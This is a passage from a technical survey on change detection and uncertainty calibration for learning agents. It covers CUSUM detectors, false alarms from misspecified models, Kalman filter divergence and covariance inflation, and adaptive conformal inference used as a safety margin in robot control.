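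In the paper's simulations, the agent earned almost as much reward as a version of UCRL2 that knew when every change would occur. However, the algorithm has no forced exploration, so a detector gets no data on a state-action pair that the agent avoids. The bound measures detection delay over the sequence of all visited states, so it may understate the delay for a rarely visited pair.

DARLING, the method in the 2026 paper of the same name, adds probing episodes in which the agent ignores its policy and chooses every action at random. Only the detector uses the results. The guarantee assumes that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability. The prescribed schedule is again very sparse. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and 50,000 episodes, the agent would make about 28 probing episodes before its first restart. These would give 560 readings, fewer than one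 for each of the 800 combinations of state, action and step to be monitored. *DARLING* reports the highest total reward on all ten of its benchmarks, but a designer with a problem of this size would need to probe far more often to detect changes from the probes alone.

The minimum-delay method of Alegre and colleagues applies CUSUM to robots with continuous states. Neural networks predict the next state and reward as a Gaussian distribution. The agent keeps one such model for each set of conditions it has met, and for each model $k$ it updates

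$$W_k\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ W_k+\log\frac{p_k(y_t)}{p_{\text{current}}(y_t)}\right).$$

When some $W_k$ exceeds the threshold, the agent switches to model $k$ and its policy. Another statistic compares the current model with a hypothetical new one. If this statistic is the largest and exceeds the threshold, the agent adds a model.

They set the threshold to 100, giving a false-alarm rate of about $10^{-43}$ per step. At this threshold, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in a single measured quantity would take about 800 readings. In their simulation of a running robot, the detector needed only a few steps, because a disabled or reversed joint makes the current model's predictions very poor. After initial training, the method performed almost as well as an ideal agent that knew of every change immediately, even when conditions changed every 25 steps. The detector did not distinguish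 a headwind from normal conditions, because the wind barely altered the robot's movement. Using one policy for both reduced the reward only slightly.

### Alarms caused by a wrong model

When the model is wrong, a detector can signal a change even though the environment is constant, because the model's best-fit parameter shifts when the agent's policy changes.

Suppose a heater's output at power $x$ is $2x-x^2/2$, the agent models it as $\theta x$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best-fit slope is 1.75 at a power of 0.5 and 1.25 at a power of 1.5. When the agent moves from low to high power, its predictions are too high by 0.75, or 1.5 standard deviations. A CUSUM detector tuned to this shift signals after about 8 readings, and the agent restarts and learns the slope of 1.25. When it returns to low power, its predictions are too low by half a standard deviation, and a detector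 tuned to that smaller shift signals after about 74 readings. An agent that alternates between the two levels keeps restarting and discarding data that are still valid.

A restart can even cause the next alarm. In the earlier bandit with rewards of −1 and −0.5, LinUCB switches to the worse action after 79 rounds. The model then predicts a reward of −0.25, but the agent receives −1. With noise of standard deviation 1, a CUSUM detector on the prediction errors raises an alarm about 33 rounds later. The restart widens the set again, so the agent returns to the better action for 79 rounds, switches, and triggers another alarm. The restarts never correct the model, but they happen to reduce the average loss from 0.5 to about 0.15 per round because they keep returning the agent to the better action.

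The way to distinguish the two causes is to compare results for the same action at different times. In the bandit, each action's average reward stays constant, so a detector that keeps a separate history for each action, as DAL does, has no reason to signal. After an alarm from a detector that monitors prediction errors, the agent can look for these patterns:

| Cause | Same action, before and after the alarm | Fits from different actions in the same period | Useful response |
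|---|---|---|---|
| The world changed | Average results differ | Agree | Restart or forget old data |
| The model is wrong but the world is constant | Average results agree | Disagree | Add features or allow for model error |
| Both | Average results differ | Disagree | Restart with a better model |
| The noise is larger than assumed | Averages agree, but results scatter too widely | Agree within the larger noise | Raise the assumed noise |

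A test at the 5% level needs about 63 readings of the same action before the alarm and 63 after it to detect a shift of half a standard deviation with 80% probability. The agent can collect the earlier readings only if it repeats some actions regularly, so a designer should choose these reference actions at the start and keep their results after every restart.

Another option is to hold the policy fixed for a while. Under a fixed policy in a constant environment, the distribution of the data and the best-fit parameter eventually settle, so alarms should become rare even if the model is wrong. If alarms continue at the same rate, the world is probably changing. The model is more likely to be wrong if alarms regularly follow a change of policy and restarts keep returning to the same few estimates.

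Hidden variables make the comparison less reliable. After a heater has run at high power for a day, the walls are warm, and the same power setting raises the room's temperature further than it would with cold walls. An agent whose model leaves out the walls would see the same action give different results, although the house had not changed. It should therefore compare readings that followed similar actions. DARLING's probing episodes partly achieve this because they always use the same random policy, but they don't help if the effects of earlier actions carry over into them.

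### What to keep after a restart

A full restart is simple but often discards data that is still valid. DAL resets everything even if only one of 100 actions has changed. When each action has its own estimate, the agent could reset only the action whose history triggered the alarm and keep testing the rest for changes. This is riskier if changes usually affect many actions at once, because the agent keeps outdated estimates until each action triggers its own alarm. In a linear model, all actions share the same parameter, so the agent can't reset one action on its own.

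The agent should also keep the readings that triggered the alarm. Alami and colleagues' detector identifies a likely change time $s$, but their algorithm keeps only data from after the alarm. If the alarm comes 74 readings after the change, all 74 are discarded, even though they describe the new situation. In a GLR test, the split with the largest $G_k$ estimates when the change occurred, and the agent can keep everything after it. For a shift of half a standard deviation, this estimate is often wrong by 10 or 20 readings, so the agent should also drop the first few readings after the split. The remaining data still tend to exaggerate the change, because the alarm sounds sooner when noise pushes the readings in the same direction as the change. An agent that needs a valid set should therefore check the new estimate against later readings.

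If old conditions can return, the agent should store what it learned about them. In Alegre and colleagues' robot simulation, the agent performed almost optimally soon after familiar conditions returned, while an agent with a single model had to relearn them. For unfamiliar conditions, their method creates a new predictive model but starts from a copy of the previous policy. It also deletes data simulated by the old model so that they can't distort the new policy. It doesn't test for another change until the new model's networks largely agree, so a second change before then can go unnoticed.

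A robust agent needs more evidence before it reuses a stored uncertainty set. The stored model that fits best may still be wrong, since the detector only compares it with the other models in the library. Until new readings confirm the stored set, the agent should calculate its worst case over the initial set.

### What to do before the alarm

The agent can't conclude that its set is still valid just because a detector hasn't raised an alarm. With a threshold of 9.21, the lack of an alarm means only that any shift of $\Delta$ standard deviations probably occurred within the last $18.4/\Delta^2$ readings of that action. This is at most about 5 readings for a shift of 2 and about 74 for a shift of 0.5. A robust agent whose floor must hold during this time has to allow for the largest possible jump in every round, because the jump may have just happened.

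A second, lower threshold can shorten the wait. At $h=4.6$, the CUSUM detector gives a first warning after about 37 readings, or 740 rounds if the agent plays the action 5% of the time. If the agent then raises the share to 50%, the remaining 37 readings take 74 more rounds, so the alarm comes after about 810 rounds instead of 1,470. False warnings are more frequent than false alarms, at about one per 1,400 readings, but the extra probing is brief because the statistic usually falls back to zero within about 40 readings. Gerogiannis and colleagues report that using a bandit algorithm to choose which actions to probe, instead of taking them in turn, also shortens the delay.

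A robust agent that switches to a safe action after a warning should still try the risky one occasionally, when a bad result would do little harm. Otherwise $W_t$ does not change, and the agent can never confirm or dismiss the warning.

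## Re-inflating the set from observed prediction errors

The designer has to decide what went wrong before choosing between a restart, a window and a looser noise bound. Another kind of safeguard doesn't require that decision. The agent compares each prediction with the outcome and enlarges its uncertainty set when predictions miss more often than they should.

### How a Kalman filter diverges

A Kalman filter tracks a changing quantity, such as a position or a temperature, from noisy readings. It keeps an estimate $\hat x$ and a variance $P$ for the error of that estimate. In the simplest case, the quantity changes between readings by a random amount with variance $Q$, known as process noise, and each reading $y$ has noise of variance $R$. For each reading the filter computes

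$$P^-=P+Q,\qquad K=\frac{P^-}{P^-+R},\qquad \hat x\leftarrow\hat x+K(y-\hat x),\qquad P\leftarrow(1-K)P^-.$$

The gain $K$ is the fraction of the prediction error by which the filter corrects its estimate. The formulas for $P$ and $K$ do not use the readings, so both shrink just as quickly when the predictions are badly wrong.

Suppose a room warms by 0.01 degrees per reading, but the designer assumes a constant temperature and sets $Q=0$. With $R=1$ and an initial $P$ of 1, the filter's standard deviation after 1,000 readings is 0.03 degrees, while its estimate is about 5 degrees too low. The next reading reveals the error, but the gain is now 0.001, so the estimate rises by only 0.005 degrees. The room warms by twice that much between readings, so the error keeps growing.

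Engineers call this divergence. *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) showed that the mean squared error can grow without limit, and demonstrated "true" and "apparent" divergence on a scalar system. True divergence usually means that the error grows without limit, as in the warming room. In apparent divergence, the error levels off, but far above what the filter's variance implies.

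### Testing the prediction errors

The prediction error $y-\hat x$ is called the innovation. If the filter's assumptions hold, its variance is $P^-+R$, so the normalised innovation squared,

$$\frac{(y-\hat x)^2}{P^-+R},$$

averages 1. For 50 scalar errors, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom and stays below about 67.5 with probability 95%. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) applies such a test to a moving window of recent readings. If each reading has three components, 50 readings give 150 degrees of freedom and a limit of about 180.

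A sum above the limit means the filter is overconfident or biased. A sum that is much too low, below about 32 for 50 scalar errors, means the filter's variances are too large. This test needs only the readings, but the corresponding test of the estimate itself needs the true state. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that the second test therefore works only in simulation or with an external reference.

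In the warming room, coverage of the filter's 95% interval falls to 50% after about 54 readings. The innovation test on the last 50 readings doesn't have an even chance of detecting the error until about the 145th reading. By then the estimate is 0.7 degrees too low and coverage is practically zero.

Many tracking systems also discard readings too far from the prediction, which is called gating. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that gating invalidates the usual interpretation of the test. Suppose a filter discards every reading more than two predicted standard deviations from its prediction. Even if the filter is correct, the normalised squares of the remaining errors average 0.77 instead of 1. If the actual errors are 25% larger than predicted, the average is 0.94, so the filter looks almost correct. However, it then discards 11%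 of the readings instead of about 5%, so a designer should monitor that share as well.

### Adding process noise

The usual remedy for divergence is to raise $Q$, which stops the gain from shrinking to zero. The table shows where the filter settles after a long run with $R=1$. The last column describes a different fault, a thermometer that reads 0.1 degrees too high in a room of constant temperature.

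| $Q$ | Gain | 95% interval on either side | Lag with a drift of 0.01 | Coverage with that drift | Average normalised innovation squared | Coverage with an offset of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 | Unlimited | Tends to 0 | Unlimited | Tends to 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 1.0 | below 0.1% | 2.0 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 61% | 1.08 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 99% | 0.96 | 99% |

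With $Q=0.0001$, the divergence is only apparent, meaning that the lag stays at 1 degree instead of growing. That is ten times the filter's standard deviation, and the innovation test nearly always detects it. With $Q=0.001$, the interval still misses the temperature 39% of the time, but a window of 50 readings fails the test only about 12% of the time, because a lag of 0.3 degrees is hard to detect in readings whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.

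The last column shows that process noise helps even when the cause of the error is unknown. It does not remove the offset, but it stops the interval from shrinking around the wrong value. It also makes the estimate permanently noisier. With $Q=0.01$ and an accurate thermometer in a room of constant temperature, the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.22 degrees, no matter how long the run is.

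Fitzgerald warned that extra process noise may or may not correct divergence. One difficulty is choosing how much to add. An agent could raise $P^-$ until the predicted variance matches the average squared error it observes. In the row for $Q=0.0001$, that average is about 2, so $P^-$ would have to rise from 0.01 to about 1. The gain would then be 0.5 and the lag only 0.01.

But the squared errors would also average 2 if the room's temperature were constant and the sensor's noise variance were 2 instead of 1. Raising the gain to 0.5 would then make the estimate follow the noise and increase the standard deviation of its error from 0.1 to 0.8. The signs of the prediction errors help distinguish the two cases, because about 84% are positive when the estimate lags, compared with half when the temperature is constant and the sensor is noisier.

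### Inflation in ensemble forecasting

A weather model can have millions of variables, too many for a forecaster to store and update a full covariance matrix. An ensemble Kalman filter runs perhaps 100 copies of the model from slightly different starting states and measures uncertainty by their spread. *Ensemble-filtered vortex modeling of strongly disturbed aerodynamic flows* (2020) explains that such a small ensemble usually underestimates the variance. Over many updates the gain, which is the weight the filter gives to new observations, can fall to zero, so the filter can diverge even if the model is right.

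Covariance inflation counteracts this by moving each copy $x_i$ away from the ensemble mean $\bar x$. *Recursive Bayesian Filters for Data Assimilation* (2009) gives the rule as

$$x_i\leftarrow\bar x+(1+\delta)(x_i-\bar x).$$

With $\delta=0.05$, each inflation raises the variance by about 10%. Inflating at every step in the scalar filter with $Q=0$ would hold the gain at 0.093, almost the same as with $Q=0.01$. It also has the same effect as discounting old data.

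After 100 steps without readings, inflating the spread by 5% at each step multiplies the variance by about 17,000, while adding process noise of 0.01 at each step increases it by only 1. Forecasters can also inflate additively, by adding a random disturbance to each copy. *Ensemble-filtered vortex modeling* recommends multiplicative inflation for errors caused by a small ensemble and additive inflation for errors in the model.

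Inflation doesn't always help. *Ensemble Kalman filtering with a divided state-space strategy* (2014) reports an experiment on coupled systems with inflation factors from 1 to 1.3 in steps of 0.05. The experiment also used localization, which weakens the exaggerated correlations that small ensembles produce between distant variables. The filter did best at an intermediate localization distance, and inflation brought no apparent benefit when localization was used.

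Constant inflation can also fail to prevent a more extreme breakdown, in which the estimate grows towards the largest number the computer can represent while the true state stays bounded. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (2015) therefore adds extra inflation only when a test indicates the filter is malfunctioning.

### Adaptive conformal inference

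Process noise and inflation still rely on a model of the errors, while conformal prediction uses the past errors directly. Suppose an agent has the sizes of 99 past prediction errors, sorted from smallest to largest. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, it is no larger than the 90th with probability 90%. The agent can therefore use the 90th error as the half-width of its next interval, whatever model made the prediction.

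The ranks are equally likely only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift violates this condition. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the method but adjust the level at which the agent reads off the quantile. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the working level. The agent uses the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors for its interval, observes the outcome, and updates

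$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ is the step size.

With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. Starting from 0.1, a miss gives 0.091, so the next interval uses the 90.9% quantile and is slightly wider. Nine hits undo that change. If the agent misses more than one in ten predictions, the level falls and the intervals widen.

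The guarantee follows from adding up the updates over $T$ predictions:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\text{err}_t-\alpha T=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

The left-hand side is the number of misses above target. The right-hand side is limited because the working level can't go far below 0 or above 1. Below 0, the agent's set contains every possible outcome, so it cannot miss and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so the agent always misses and the level falls. Dividing by $T$ gives

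$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

This holds for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chooses. In the example, the limit is $91/T$, so after 1,000 predictions the miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%, and after 10,000 it must be between 9.1% and 10.9%.

The sum also shows how many extra misses it takes to widen the set. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and suddenly double in size. If the agent keeps using quantiles of the old errors, the working level has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.005 to bring the miss rate down to 16%. With a step size of 0.01, this takes $0.095/0.01=9.5$ more misses than the target allows, spread over about 50 predictions. A step size of 0.05 would reduce the excess to about two misses, but three misses in a row would push the level from 0.1 to below zero, and the agent's next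 set would contain every outcome.

If nothing changes, a shrinking step size lets the intervals settle. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that suitable schedules preserve long-run coverage and converge to the right quantile when the data are independent and identically distributed. But once the step size is small, the agent reacts slowly to a later change. At a step size of 0.001, the same widening would take 95 excess misses.

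Gibbs and Candès tested a fixed step size of 0.005 on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They refitted a standard volatility model to the last 1,250 trading days and measured coverage over windows of 500 days. They show four cases in detail, chosen because the non-adaptive method clearly failed in them. In those cases, adaptive coverage stayed within the variation expected if misses were independent and occurred 10% of the time. The non-adaptive intervals for Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis.

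Prediction sets can have the correct average coverage without being useful. For example, an agent that outputs every possible outcome nine times out of ten, and an empty set the tenth time, has a miss rate of exactly 10%. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that long-run coverage does not guarantee informative sets or reliable coverage at any particular time. A follow-up method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) has bounds over shorter periods and adapts to an unknown rate of change, but interpreting these as coverage bounds requires a smoothness assumption about the errors.

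### Results in control and reinforcement learning

A controller can use the conformal interval as a safety margin. In *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025) simulated a robot that learned its own dynamics while avoiding a round obstacle. It allowed an action only if the predicted safety of the result exceeded the current error quantile. The robot hit the obstacle when it ran without this margin. Adding the margin prevented collisions in all ten learning runs of 50 episodes, although the robot came within about 0.007 of the obstacle, which had a radius of 0.6. Zhou, Zhang and Luo claim a minimum probability of safety at each step, but the formula behind their theorem assumes exchangeable errors. The adaptive update alone provides a guarantee only on average over time.

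*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) simulates a quadcopter flying through a narrow gap in changing wind. The method compares the quadcopter's actual movement over the last planning period with the movement its model predicted, because measuring the model's error directly would require measuring acceleration, which the quadcopter can't do. It then converts the difference into a bound on the error, which requires a known limit on how fast the error can change.

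The bound held 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%. A controller that used a disturbance observer instead had 50% coverage and hit an obstacle. When Cherenson and Panagou stopped the model from learning, its errors grew. Calibration still kept coverage at 94%, but it widened the margin so much that the quadcopter could no longer fit through the gap.

The flight lasted five seconds, with 20 control steps per second. The method keeps ten separate thresholds and updates them in turn, so each would have had about nine updates. A guarantee about the long-run average is weak after so few updates, so the high coverage must have depended largely on the starting values and step sizes.

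*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses prediction errors to decide when a backup policy should take over. A neural network predicts how safe each action is, and the margin on its prediction grows after it overestimates safety. In a simulated driving task of 1,000 steps, replacing a fixed margin with an adaptive one, with a target miss rate of 0.1, reduced the average number of steps the network rated as unsafe from 140 to 20. It also reduced the average number of goals reached from 1.16 to 0.80, compared with 5.92 for a policy without a safety filter. The guarantee concerns the network's own safety ratings, so a hazard that the network never recognises does not count as a miss.

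The standard update also treats a near miss and a crash alike. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) replaces $\text{err}_t$ with $\text{err}_t(1+\beta c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the cost of the safety violation, between 0 and 1. With $\beta=10$ and a cost of 0.5, a miss lowers the working level by 0.059 instead of 0.009. In one simulation with changing dynamics, the standard method had ten violations before it recovered, and the cost-aware method had one.

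On the MountainCar task, with a target of 0.1, their method reduced the share of steps with a violation from 5.98% to 1.53%. But the standard method with a stricter target of 0.01 had violations in only 0.89% of steps. It also had a lower average cost and slightly better task performance than their method with a target of 0.1. For this task, at least, a designer could get most of the benefit by using the standard method with a lower target.

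### Good predictions from a wrong parameter set

All these methods calibrate predictions of observed outcomes, which does not guarantee coverage of the parameter. In the table above, the filter with $Q=0.001$ would predict the next reading to within about 2 degrees. About 94% of readings fall inside that interval, but the interval for the temperature itself contains the true temperature 61% of the time. Adaptive conformal inference with a 5% target would hardly widen either interval, because the coverage of the readings is already close to the nominal 95%.

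With a constant offset and $Q=0$, the interval shrinks around the wrong temperature, but predictions of the next reading stay accurate, so there are no excess misses to trigger a widening. This may not matter to a controller that only has to keep the next reading within limits, but it does to a robust agent that uses its parameter set to calculate a worst case over many steps or for other actions.

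Actions that the agent doesn't take produce no prediction errors, and rare actions produce few. Suppose an agent takes one action in 95% of rounds and another in 5%, and uses a single working level for both. If its predictions miss 7.4% of the time for the common action and 60% of the time for the rare one, the overall miss rate is still 10%. If the agent then switches to the rare action, its intervals will be far too narrow.

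*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) handles policy changes by calculating how far a new policy could shift the error distribution and allowing for that shift before the next episode. A simpler precaution is to keep a separate working level for each action, but the level for a rare action then adjusts slowly.
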